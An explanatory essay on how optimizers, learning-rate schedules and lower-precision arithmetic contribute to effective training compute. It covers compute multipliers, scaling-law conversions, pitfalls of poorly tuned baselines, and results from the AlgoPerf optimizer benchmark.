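# How much optimizers, learning-rate schedules and numerical precision add to effective compute

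## What effective compute is and what raises it

Effective compute measures how much training an AI model has received, adjusted for the efficiency of the training method. Researchers count the floating-point operations (FLOP) used in training and multiply that count by the efficiency gained over a baseline method, so the result depends on the baseline chosen. A floating-point operation is a single addition or multiplication on numbers with a fractional part. If a developer uses 10²⁴ FLOP and the baseline would have needed twice as many to produce an equally good model, the effective compute is 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP relative to that baseline.

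Hernandez and Brown (2020) made an early estimate of effective compute in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They started from an existing estimate that the number of operations used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. They found that the operations needed to match AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012, fell by a factor of 25 over the same years. Multiplying the two gave a 7.5-million-fold rise in effective compute. They listed several gains that the factor of 25 left out, including lower-precision arithmetic and fuller use of the chips. Better optimizers and learning-rate schedules belong in the same group, since all four can make training cheaper without changing the model's architecture or its data.

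### How a language model trains

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Given some text, it computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. In pretraining, the long first stage of training, developers run the model on enormous amounts of text and adjust the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Later stages teach the model to follow instructions or to reason through problems. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, notes that too little public data exists on the computation used in those later stages to work out a reliable trend, so most efficiency estimates concern pretraining.

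The loss is the score that pretraining is designed to lower. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, averaged over all tokens in the text. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14 percent on the correct token, and a loss of 1.8 to about 17 percent.

Each training step has a forward pass, in which the model makes predictions on a batch of text, and a backward pass, which computes the gradient. For each weight, the gradient gives the direction and rate at which the loss would change if that weight increased slightly. The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. The simplest, stochastic gradient descent, moves each weight a small distance against its gradient. AdamW, long the default for language models, keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient, and uses them to give each weight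 a separate step size. Muon, its best-known recent alternative, handles a whole matrix of weights at once and evens out the update so that a few directions don't dominate it. If an optimizer reaches the same loss in fewer steps, the run needs fewer operations.

The learning rate sets the overall size of the updates, and the learning-rate schedule sets how it changes during training. A common schedule raises it quickly from near zero and then lowers it along a smooth curve, so that the weights move fast early on and settle toward the end. The schedule has to suit the length of the run. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) got the best final loss at every model size when the schedule ended at about the same point as the training data. Schedules can also distort measurements of efficiency. Many of the image models that Hernandez and Brown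 tested reached the target accuracy at exactly the 31st pass through the data, because the standard schedule cut the learning rate tenfold at that point. When they smoothed the schedule, measured efficiency often rose by a factor of 2 to 4, though final accuracy hardly changed.

Numerical precision is the number of bits the chip uses for each value: 32 in the format FP32, 16 in FP16, 8 in FP8 and 4 in FP4. With fewer bits, the chip rounds more coarsely and can represent a narrower range of values, but it performs more operations per second and moves less data. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, put the peak speed of Nvidia's H100 chip at close to 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in FP16 and say that FP8 is typically twice as fast. Developers usually do the matrix multiplications, which account for nearly all the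 operations, in a narrow format and keep some other steps in FP32.

### Counting operations and predicting the loss

A simple convention gives the number of operations in a pretraining run:

C = 6ND

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. For each token, the forward pass uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, and the backward pass takes about twice as many operations, which gives the total of 6. In a mixture-of-experts model, which activates only some of its parameters for each token, N includes only the active ones. The formula omits part of the work of attention, the mechanism by which a model relates tokens to one another. That part grows with the length of the text the model handles at once, but it is small for ordinary lengths. Erben and colleagues checked the formula on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and got 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, compared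 with 4.06 × 10²⁵ from a detailed calculation.

A scaling law connects these quantities to the loss. It is a formula that researchers fit to the results of many training runs and then use to predict the loss of a run that nobody has done. The version from Hoffmann and colleagues, who fitted it to more than 400 models, has become the standard one:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

The term with N is the loss added by the model's limited size, and it shrinks as the model grows. The term with D is the loss added by limited training, and it shrinks with more training. Together they make up the reducible loss, the only part that a better method or a bigger budget can lower. E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect model of the text, because nobody can predict exactly what a writer will put next.

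The constants need some care. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, rebuilt 240 of the original data points from a published figure and found that the 2022 constants fitted them poorly. Hoffmann's team confirmed the reason: their fitting procedure had stopped too early. Besiroglu and colleagues' replacement is

L = 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658 + 1.8172

Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens to test their conclusions. Training took 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.4 × 10¹²), or about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. The size term is 0.081 and the data term 0.075, so the reducible loss is 0.157 and the predicted loss 1.974. If the developer doubles the computation by increasing size and data by a factor of √2 each, the predicted loss falls to 1.956. That is a drop of less than 1 percent in the total loss but almost 12 percent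 in the reducible loss, so a method that lowers a large model's loss by only 0.01 or 0.02 can have the same effect as a great deal of extra computation.

The floor is also an estimate, and the answer depends on it. With the unrounded 2022 constants, the same arithmetic puts the floor at 1.693 and Chinchilla's reducible loss at 0.227. That reducible loss is nearly 50 percent larger than with the newer constants, although the total predicted loss differs by only 0.05. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still gives the older constants, with β rounded to 0.28. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that this rounding inflates the data term by about 13 percent for a dataset of 100 billion tokens.

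### The accounting identity

The other way to count operations is from the hardware: how many chips ran, for how long, how fast they could go, and how much of that speed the run really used. Erben and colleagues write training compute as the product of these quantities. Multiplying by the efficiency of the method gives effective compute:

**effective compute = chips × time × peak FLOP/s at the chosen precision × utilization × compute multiplier**

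Utilization is the number of operations a run needs divided by the number its chips could have done at peak speed in the same time. It stays well below 1 because chips spend time waiting for data from memory, other chips, or an earlier step in the calculation. Erben and colleagues give 20 to 60 percent as the usual range for language models. Epoch AI's guide to its model database, *Estimation*, gives 30 to 50 percent for large runs. Because outsiders usually have to guess the utilization, Epoch AI prefers to calculate the number of operations from the model's size and data when it can.

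The compute multiplier is how many times more computation the old method needs to match the new one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, define it as a function f(C), where training with the new method on C/f(C) operations matches training with the old method on C operations. The gain can therefore grow or shrink with the size of the run. People in industry use the term more loosely. Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that developers regularly find multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes 2 and rarely 10, but he included ways of running a model more efficiently on its hardware and said that new chips have the same effect. Those gains belong to other factors in the identity, so multiplying an industry figure by utilization or peak speed may count them twice.

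Llama 3.1 405B shows where each kind of advance enters the calculation. Meta trained it on 16,384 H100 chips. Running constantly at a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each, they would need about 27 days to do 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. At an assumed utilization of 40 percent, the run takes 67 days. Three hypothetical improvements would shorten it as follows.

- A better optimizer or schedule with a compute multiplier of 1.25 cuts the operations needed for the same loss to about 3.0 × 10²⁵, and the run takes 54 days.
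- Software engineering that lifts utilization from 40 to 50 percent also brings the run down to 54 days, but the chips still do 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations.
- A move from FP16 to FP8, if it doubles peak speed and leaves utilization alone, cuts the run to about 34 days, again with no change in the number of operations.

The difference between these matters for compute accounting because a count of operations includes only the optimizer's contribution, though a developer with a deadline might not care which it gets. Epoch AI's database makes no adjustment for number format, so an operation in FP16 counts the same as one in FP32. Gundlach and colleagues mention FlashAttention, which computes attention with less traffic to and from memory, as an advance that saves time and energy without changing the FLOP count.

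The factors are not fully independent. Coarser rounding can leave the model with a slightly higher loss, which is most naturally recorded as a lower compute multiplier. If FP8 doubled the speed but the rounding raised the loss as much as losing 5 percent of the computation would, the net gain would be 2 × 0.95, or 1.9. Similarly, an optimizer that needs fewer steps but takes longer over each one raises the multiplier and lowers utilization, because the 6ND formula counts the forward and backward passes but not the optimizer's own arithmetic. A paper that reports only the steps saved therefore overstates the optimizer's benefit.

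Gains of this kind rarely make training runs shorter or cheaper. Amodei says companies put the savings into training more capable models because these are worth so much, so the physical factors keep growing as well. Epoch AI found that in the largest training runs since 2018, the number of chips grew by a factor of about 1.7 a year, training time by 1.5 and peak speed per chip by 1.4. Utilization seemed to grow by a factor of 1.1 a year, but only 22 models had usable figures. Peak speed can rise because the chips are better or because the number format is narrower, and only the second is a gain from precision.

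### How much comes from optimization and numerics

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by crediting better methods with any improvement in models beyond what growth in computation would predict. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to the way economists estimate productivity growth, as the part of economic growth that extra labor and capital do not explain. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues took a similar approach in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024). They let "effective" parameters and data grow exponentially over time in the scaling law, fitted it to language models from 2012 to 2023, and concluded that the computation needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months.

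A remainder of this sort combines the effects of architecture, data, tokenization, optimizers and schedules, along with any error in the assumed scaling law, without separating them. Most of the effect of lower precision is counted elsewhere. Ho and colleagues count computation as 6ND, so a switch to FP8 that doubles a chip's speed counts as more physical computation in their method, and only the harm from rounding could affect the algorithmic remainder. Estimating how much efficiency progress comes from optimization and numerics therefore requires different evidence for two questions: how much of the measured fall in operations is due to optimizers and schedules, and how much more arithmetic developers get from the same chips by using fewer bits.

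Forecasters who project effective compute need to know how much each source of gains contributes, because the number of bits can be halved only a few times, while better training methods have no such obvious limit. Regulators need to know because rules such as the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP count operations. A better optimizer can bring a model of the same ability under the threshold, while lower-precision arithmetic lets a developer reach the threshold with less chip time.

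## Converting a training improvement into a compute multiplier

In experiments, better optimizers and schedules lower the loss or shorten the run. To compare these gains with a growing chip budget, a forecaster must first convert them into operations, using a compute multiplier. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed this measure in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, under the name compute-equivalent gain. They used it to compare techniques such as web browsing and better prompts, which raise scores on different tests in different units.

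### The multiplier as a function of scale

Gundlach and colleagues define a function f(C) such that a new method needs C/f(C) operations to match the result the old method gets with C. If the old method needs 10²⁴ operations and the new one 8 × 10²³, then f(10²⁴) = 1.25. A single multiplier is the value of f at one C, and it applies at other scales only if f is constant.

Scaling laws show when that happens. Suppose the loss of each method falls with computation as

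L = E + K/C^γ

where E is the floor, K sets the height of the curve and γ its steepness. Give the old method K₁ and γ₁, the new one K₂ and γ₂, and let them share a floor. Setting the two losses equal gives

f(C) = (K₁/K₂)^(1/γ₂) × C^(1 − γ₁/γ₂)

If the exponents are equal, C drops out and the multiplier is the same at every scale. *Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning* (2026) applies a version of this argument to two architectures, with the shared exponent as an explicit hypothesis. If the new method has the larger exponent, its advantage grows without limit as C grows. According to *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026), improvements in the constant factor are more common than improvements in the exponent.

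Gundlach and colleagues found that the compute multiplier between the Transformer, the architecture behind current language models, and the older LSTM changes with the target loss. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the Transformer to reach a loss 3.4 above the floor, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5 above it, so a multiplier measured at one scale can be misleading at another. The multiplier can also be undefined. If the old method's loss levels off above the better model's, no amount of computation will let it catch up.

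### The procedure

1. Choose a yardstick, either the loss on a fixed set of held-out text or the score on a benchmark, and use it for both methods.
2. Train the old method at several scales. Tune its settings, and at each scale use the split between model size and data that gives the best result. Plot performance against operations.
3. Train the new method in the same way.
4. Pick a level of performance and find how many operations each method needs to reach it.
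5. Divide the old method's operations by the new method's, and report the result together with the level or scale at which it holds.

Davidson and colleagues require the best split in step 2 because otherwise C isn't the least computation that reaches the given performance, and part of the measured gain may come from correcting a badly proportioned model. Step 5 matters when f is not constant. *Hierarchical Residuals* (2026), a study of an architecture change, estimates that the baseline needs 1.30 times the operations to reach a validation loss of 3.00, which gives both the multiplier and the performance level at which it applies. The 1.58× figure in *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* (2026) is an average over four model scales, so it doesn't show whether the gain grew or shrank with scale.

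Most of the disagreement between estimates arises in step 4, where researchers use different methods. Some compare the operations needed to reach a fixed loss, some use a fitted curve to convert a loss gap into a compute multiplier, and others find the point where a benchmark curve reaches a reference score.

### Operations needed to reach a fixed loss

The most direct approach is to divide the number of tokens the baseline needs to reach a target loss by the number the improved method needs. Essential AI (2025) compared AdamW with Muon this way in *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* and found that Muon needed 10 to 15 percent fewer tokens. A saving of a fraction s corresponds to a multiplier of 1/(1 − s), so the range is 1/0.90 to 1/0.85, or 1.11× to 1.18×. The percentage saved and the percentage gain in the multiplier are close when savings are small, but a 50 percent saving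 is a 2× multiplier.

For a model of fixed size, the ratio of tokens equals the ratio of operations under the 6ND formula. An optimizer can also change the best model size, so the fixed-size comparison could miss some of the gain. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, found that the best number of training tokens per parameter was 9.6 with AdamW and 7.4 with Muon, a ratio of 1.3. They measured a compute multiplier of about 1.4×. These two ratios should agree if Muon only makes each token more effective and doesn't change the effect of model size, and in that case the token saving at fixed size is the whole gain.

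An optimizer that needs fewer tokens may not shorten the training run. In the paired experiments of *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), Muon reached a lower test loss than AdamW in all 20 comparisons on equal data. But AdamW was ahead on language models in wall-clock time, because the reference implementation of Muon spent over half of the training time computing its updates.

The choice of performance target also needs justifying. For their tests of single components, Gundlach and colleagues used a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every variant of a 3.6-million-parameter model could reach. A model at that loss is very weak, typically giving the correct token a probability of about half a percent. They argue that the choice is harmless because the multipliers of these components are roughly constant over the scales they tested. When multipliers aren't constant, an easy target can hide progress.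 Hernandez and Brown used AlexNet's accuracy as the target and found that the computation needed to reach it halved every 16 months. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) put the doubling time of effective compute at about nine months and attributed part of the difference to AlexNet's accuracy being an easy target.

### Converting a loss gap through a power law

Often researchers have trained both methods with the same computation and know only that one ended with a lower loss. They can then use the old method's scaling law to work out how much more computation it would need to close the gap. Write L₁ for the old method's loss and L₂ for the new method's. Solving the law for C at both losses and dividing, the coefficient K cancels:

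**multiplier = ((L₁ − E)/(L₂ − E))^(1/γ)**

Gundlach and colleagues fitted a loss floor of 1.9 and an exponent of 0.093 for their modern Transformer. If a better schedule lowers the loss from 2.90 to 2.88, the reducible loss falls from 1.00 to 0.98, or 2 percent. The compute multiplier is then (1.00/0.98)^(1/0.093), or about 1.24×.

The compute multiplier depends on the fitted loss floor and exponent. Other teams have published floors from 1.68 to 2.01 for web text, and their exponents vary even more.

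| Floor | Exponent γ | Where the numbers come from | Value of 2.90 → 2.88 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.90 | 0.093 | Gundlach and colleagues' fit | 1.24× |
| 1.68 | 0.093 | lowest floor, same exponent | 1.19× |
| 2.01 | 0.093 | highest floor, same exponent | 1.28× |
| 1.69 | 0.154 | Hoffmann and colleagues' 2022 law | 1.11× |
| none | 0.05 | typical fit to total loss | 1.15× |

Keeping the exponent while changing the floor is reasonable for the second and third rows, because Gundlach and colleagues found that their exponents barely changed when they refitted with different floors. The 2022 law comes from different text and a different tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. Its exponent therefore belongs to a different loss scale, and there is no reason to expect it to correctly convert a gap measured on Gundlach and colleagues' data. For the same reason, the fitted floors of 2.101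 in *Hierarchical Residuals* and 0.72 in *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* don't contradict each other, but using a floor from another study can make the conversion badly wrong.

The loss floor matters more as models improve. The 2022 law and Besiroglu and colleagues' correction of it describe nearly the same experiments, and under both, a fall in loss from 2.90 to 2.88 is worth about 1.11× the compute. A fall from 1.97 to 1.95, near the loss predicted for Chinchilla, is worth about 1.6× under the older law and 2.2× under the newer one, because the reducible loss is now so small that an error of 0.13 in the floor nearly doubles it.

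Some researchers avoid choosing a floor by fitting a power law to the total loss. In *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026), the exponent was near 0.05 for all three optimizers tested, and AdamW needed 1.55 times as much compute as Muon to reach a loss of 2.635. The reported interval, 1.49 to 1.63, came from resampling the fitted points, so it reflects scatter in those points but not uncertainty about the form of the curve or the tuning. Qiu and colleagues note that with an exponent of 0.05, a 2 percent change in loss can mean a 40 percent change in estimated compute. That 2 percent is measured on the total loss, so it is a much larger change than the 2 percent of reducible loss in the worked example.

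On the paper's own data, the shortcut gives nearly the same multiplier as the paper's main method. For a 190-million-parameter model, the best loss was 3.236 with AdamW and 3.178 with Muon, a gap of 1.8 percent, which an exponent of 0.05 converts to 1.44×. The main method, which draws straight lines between AdamW's measured results on logarithmic axes, gave about 1.4×. A fit with no floor on the loss works well over a narrow range like this one, but it can't hold indefinitely because it implies that enough compute would bring the loss to zero.

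Giving each method its own floor is also a problem, because the floor is supposed to be a property of the text and not depend on the optimizer. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025), the separate fits gave floors of 1.73 for AdamW and 1.81 for Muon.

### Finding the reference score on a benchmark curve

With a benchmark, researchers train a model with the old method at a chosen scale, record its score, and find the least compute at which the new method reaches that score. Suppose the old method scores 50 percent after 4 × 10¹⁸ operations, and the new one scores 46, 50 and 54 percent after 1, 2 and 4 × 10¹⁸. The new method first reaches 50 percent at 2 × 10¹⁸, so the multiplier is 2×.

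The rule uses the leftmost crossing because a noisy curve can cross the reference score more than once. This choice favors the new method, since one lucky result at a small scale can produce an early crossing. Averaging several runs at each scale reduces this bias.

Researchers can also fit a formula to benchmark scores. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) fits the negative logarithm of the pass rate to a power law in pretraining computation, with its own floor. The exponent rises with the number of attempts the model gets at each problem, so the choice of how many attempts to allow can change how much computation a given gain is worth.

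When the old method has no results at the right scale, a comparison may give only a bound on the compute multiplier. Davidson and colleagues reported that Toolformer, a small model fine-tuned to use tools such as a calculator, beat the much larger GPT-3 on tests of math and factual knowledge. GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training computation, so the multiplier on those tests was more than 20×.

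### Common errors

Comparing a finished run with an unfinished one distorts the multiplier, because loss drops quickly near the end of training as the learning rate falls. If the new method passes the old method's final loss 80 percent of the way through a run of the same length, the apparent multiplier is 1.25×. But a shorter run of the new method would have lowered its learning rate sooner and reached that loss with fewer tokens, so the true gain is larger. Comparing the old method midway through its run with the new one at the end overstates the gain. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) avoids both errors by keeping the learning rate constant in one long run, then splitting off a copy at each compute target and lowering the copy's learning rate to finish it. *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026) estimates its gain from a power law fitted to the lower edge of three baseline training curves.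 Those curves include the late drop, which can make the fitted law too steep and the estimated gain too small.

**Comparing losses on different text.** Losses are comparable only when they are measured on the same text. A model with a loss of 2.9 on news articles differs in quality from one with a loss of 2.9 on computer code. Changing the tokenizer also changes the loss per token, because longer tokens are harder to predict. Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes instead of tokens removes most of this effect.

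**Treating noise as a gain.** Qiu and colleagues estimate that identical runs differ by about 0.1 percent in final loss. At an exponent of 0.05, that difference corresponds to 2 percent in computation, so one pair of runs can't establish a multiplier of 1.02×. Benchmark scores are much noisier. On a test of 1,000 questions, a score near 50 percent has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. In the benchmark example above, where doubling the computation adds four points, one standard error corresponds to a factor of about 1.3 in computation.

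The worked example extrapolates beyond the tested scales. On Gundlach and colleagues' curve, a loss of 2.90 takes about 6.5 × 10²⁰ operations, but their largest Transformer run used roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ by the 6ND formula. Their sensitivity analysis gives an idea of the risk. They estimate total progress since 2012 at 3,360×, but the estimate ranged from 485× to 35,860× when they changed the gap between the LSTM's and the Transformer's exponents by 25 percent either way, even with the curve fixed to match the data at 10¹⁶ operations.

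If both methods run at the same scales, the better one's largest run reaches a lower loss than any of the old method's runs, so estimating how much compute the old method would need to match it requires extrapolation, which is easy to overlook. Qiu and colleagues extend the line through AdamW's nearest two results. Starting from the old method's largest run and finding where the new method's curve reaches the same loss avoids extrapolation. The answer then lies between measured runs and is exactly f(C) at the largest C tested.

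### Loss or benchmark

Loss is the better starting point for optimizers and schedules, because the text stays the same and the measurement is precise. Improvements in data usually call for a benchmark, since changing the training text can change what the loss means, but benchmark multipliers vary enormously. For InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, Davidson and colleagues calculated a gain of more than 3,900× on instruction following, more than 130× on some other language tests, and no gain on many more. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that the computation needed for a fixed capability fell by anywhere from 2× to 400× a year, and describes its method as quite unreliable. It gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training computation. Annualizing that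 comparison would imply progress of 5¹², or about 240 million times, a year.

If loss predicted benchmark scores perfectly, it would hardly matter which of the two was used to calculate the multiplier. Some evidence suggests that it does, within limits. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) found that models trained on repeated and on paraphrased text fell on a single curve relating validation loss to benchmark performance, and concluded that loss is a "sufficient statistic" for later capability. That comparison varied how the models saw their data, so it doesn't settle whether models with equal loss are equally useful when different optimizers produced them, or after further training. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cautions that no published work gives a clean function from computation to multiplier for performance after all stages of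 training.

The best evidence against relying on pretraining loss alone comes from Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*. They pretrained models of 30 million to 600 million parameters with Muon and AdamW, then fine-tuned them on four specialized datasets, in nearly 600 pretraining runs and 29,000 fine-tuning runs. For each model they measured how well it learned the new material and how much it forgot of the old. Muon had the lower pretraining loss at every amount of pretraining data. It also did better after fine-tuning when there was little pretraining data, but AdamW overtook it when there was more. On a dataset of mathematical questions, this happened at 320 tokens per parameter for the smallest models and 10 for the largest, compared with the 20 used to train Chinchilla.

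The reversal also appeared when they chose the pretraining settings that gave the best outcome after fine-tuning, so tuning for the wrong target doesn't fully explain it. They attribute it to how firmly a model prefers the right token, measured as the gap between the correct token's raw score and the average score of the wrong ones, divided by the spread among the wrong ones. When this ratio is high, small disturbances such as fine-tuning are less likely to push a wrong token to the top. Muon's models had the higher ratio at small data budgets and AdamW's at large ones, which matches the reversal. They proved a similar trend only for a much simpler model, with plain gradient descent in place of AdamW, so the mechanism is plausible but unconfirmed at larger scales.

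For the 600-million-parameter models past the crossover, Muon's multiplier would be above 1 if it were based on pretraining loss, but below 1 if it were based on the trade-off after fine-tuning, because AdamW reaches the same result there with less computation.

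## Choosing and tuning the baseline

A compute multiplier has the old method's operations in its numerator, so anything that makes the old method look less efficient inflates the multiplier. The easiest way to do this, often by accident, is to tune the old method badly. Every optimizer has hyperparameters, which are settings that developers choose before training begins. They include the learning rate and weight decay, which controls how strongly the optimizer pulls weights toward zero. To tune these settings, researchers define a search space, which gives a range for each, then train a model with a number of combinations and keep the best result. Each of these training runs is called a trial.

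### How unequal tuning creates a gain

Suppose a new optimizer is just AdamW under another name. With settings drawn at random from the same search space, a trial of either one is equally likely to end at any loss between 2.88 and 3.00. The best of n trials then lies, on average, 0.12/(n + 1) above 2.88. A researcher who runs 50 trials of the new optimizer and 5 of AdamW can expect best losses of about 2.882 and 2.900. On Gundlach and colleagues' curve for the Transformer, that gap is equivalent to 1.21× the computation. This apparent gain comes only from running more trials, yet it is larger than the gain Essential AI measured for Muon.

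Giving each method 5 trials removes the bias, but the result is still noisy. The difference between the two best losses has a standard deviation of about 0.024, equivalent to a factor of roughly 1.3 in compute in either direction. With 50 trials each, the standard deviation shrinks to about 0.003, or 4 percent in compute.

A baseline's strength depends on the hyperparameter ranges searched as well as the number of trials. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms*, Dahl, Schneider and colleagues (2023) defined a broad search space for AdamW and a narrow one inside it. They ran 100 trials from each on eight training tasks, then repeatedly drew 20 of the results at random and kept the best, to simulate a budget of 20 trials. The narrow space gave the better median result on all eight tasks. On ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, the median error was 23.3 percent with the narrow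 space and 24.3 percent with the broad one. With enough trials the broad space would do at least as well, but with only 20, too many of them land on poor settings. Both spaces looked reasonable in advance, so a researcher could use either and truthfully report 20 trials of AdamW.

Copying settings from elsewhere is no safer. Dahl and colleagues compared 100 AdamW settings on eight tasks, and the one that held up best across all eight was still 19.5 percent worse than the best setting on at least one task. Using the same settings for both optimizers doesn't make a comparison fair either. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, the best weight decay was about 0.6 for the Lion optimizer and about 0.1 for AdamW.

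A baseline can also be well tuned for the wrong goal. Dahl and colleagues tuned AdamW on ResNet-50 separately for 186,666 and 233,333 training steps, stretching the learning-rate schedule to fit each run. They then repeated the best run of each length with 20 random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the data. The median error was 22.7 percent for the short runs and 22.6 percent for the long ones, a difference that was hard to distinguish from the variation between seeds. Researchers competing for the lowest error have good reason to publish something like the longer run. Anyone who later matched it with a new optimizer in 186,666 steps could claim a 1.25× gain, even though AdamW reaches nearly the same error in that many steps.

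### Documented cases

In 2017 Wilson and colleagues reported that Adam and similar optimizers did much worse on new data than stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum, which smooths the updates by averaging over recent gradients. In *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning* (2019), Choi, Shallue and colleagues argued that contradictory results of this kind came mainly from differences in tuning. Rankings changed depending on which settings were tuned. For example, many researchers left two of Adam's constants at their default values, and tuning them improved Adam significantly. For each optimizer, Choi and colleagues first searched a large space of settings, used the results to choose a final space, and then checked that the best values were not near its edges. They acknowledged that the effort behind such choices is hard to measure, because experience with particular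 models guides the first guess.

Schmidt, Schneider and Hennig (2021), in *Descending through a Crowded Valley*, listed more than a hundred optimizers and compared fifteen of them with up to 75 tuning runs each. They pointed out that Adam is effectively several optimizers, depending on which settings are tuned. With only the learning rate tuned, it is easy to use but limited, while with all four main settings tuned it can imitate SGD. The best optimizer depended on the task, and unequal tuning could explain most of the claimed speedups. Most of their tasks were small, and their search spaces, based on statements in the original papers, may not show each method at its best.

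In *No Train No Gain* (2023), Kaddour and colleagues tested methods for faster training on language models like BERT and T5, two early Transformers. They found that the speedups disappeared when all methods had the same training budget. Tuned AdamW stayed competitive, and the ranking of optimizers could reverse as the learning rate fell.

The clearest recent example of a poorly tuned baseline is AdamW with settings from the 2020 GPT-3 paper, which later researchers often reused on a model of about 100 million parameters. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* shows that tuning the learning rate alone makes this baseline up to 2× faster. The papers that introduced Sophia and MARS, two rivals to AdamW, compared against this baseline and each claimed a gain of about 2×. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers*, no optimizer gained more than 1.4× over a properly tuned AdamW.

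A single missing setting can also weaken a baseline. Srećković and colleagues reported in 2025 that careful settings narrow the gap between SGD and Adam, and Dahl and colleagues demonstrated the effect of one setting on a small image classifier. SGD with Nesterov momentum had an error of 3.8 percent and AdamW 4.1 percent. After a minor change to the model's last block, SGD's error rose to 7.3 percent, while AdamW's was 4.2 percent. The change had made the early steps unstable at high learning rates. When Dahl and colleagues added a warmup, raising the learning rate gradually over the first 1,000 steps, SGD's error returned to 3.8 percent, again lower than AdamW's. Without the warmup, a researcher would have credited AdamW with a large advantage.

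### The AlgoPerf benchmark

People who introduce a new optimizer usually supply most of the evidence for it and choose the baseline. Dahl and colleagues designed AlgoPerf, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, to end this conflict of interest. Inventors submit their training method as code, and the organizers run every submission on identical machines with eight Nvidia V100 chips. A submission may control the update rule, the learning-rate schedule, the selection of training examples and the batch size, but it can't change the model or the target.

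AlgoPerf has eight fixed workloads, each with a model, a dataset, a time limit and a target score on held-out data. It measures how long training takes to first reach the target. Dahl and colleagues chose this measure because two loss curves often cross, which leaves no clear winner. In their example, two Adam runs on ResNet-50 ended at 24.0 and 24.4 percent error after swapping the lead several times during training.

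Submissions follow one of two tuning rules. Under the external-tuning rule, a submission comes with one search space for all workloads, or a list of five settings. The organizers run five trials on each workload and count the fastest. They repeat the whole search five times with different seeds and take the median, which reduces the effect of luck in a search of only five trials. Under the self-tuning rule, each submission gets a single run with a time limit three times as long, and any tuning counts toward that time.

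After submissions closed, the organizers also drew six variants of the workloads, such as a speech model with a different normalization layer, and tested the submissions on them. A method that failed on a variant, or took more than four times as long as the fastest method, lost its score on the original workload.

To combine the workloads, the organizers calculate the fraction that a submission finished within τ times the fastest time on each workload, for every τ from 1 to 4. The score is the average of this fraction over that range, so a submission that is fastest on every workload scores 1. If a submission is fastest on half the workloads and takes twice as long as the winner on the rest, its fraction is 0.5 up to τ = 2 and 1 after that, for a score of (0.5 × 1 + 1 × 2)/3, or 0.83. If it misses the target on the rest instead, it scores 0.5. The score therefore favors submissions that reliably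 reach the target over those that are only occasionally the fastest.

### Results of the first competition

*Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) analyzed the results of the first competition, which drew 18 submissions from 10 teams. The baseline for external tuning was NadamW, a variant of AdamW with Nesterov momentum, with learning-rate warmup and smooth decay. Dahl and colleagues had chosen its search space after tens of thousands of trials, which made the baseline hard to beat.

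Distributed Shampoo, a matrix-based optimizer like Muon, won the AlgoPerf competition under external tuning. The submission, from a team at Meta, scored 0.7784 against 0.5707 for the baseline (Schneider, 2025, *The Results of the Inaugural AlgoPerf Competition*). The table gives the share of the time limit each needed.

| Workload | Time limit | Shampoo | Baseline | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
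| Ad-click prediction | 2.1 hours | 65% | 94% | 31% |
| MRI reconstruction | 2.5 hours | 15% | 23% | 35% |
| Images, ResNet-50 | 17.5 hours | missed | missed | – |
| Images, Transformer | 21.5 hours | 43% | 91% | 53% |
| Speech, Conformer | 17.0 hours | 78% | 90% | 13% |
| Speech, DeepSpeech | 15.4 hours | 62% | 65% | 5% |
| Molecular properties | 5.1 hours | 18% | 42% | 57% |
| Translation, Transformer | 13.4 hours | 80% | 86% | 7% |

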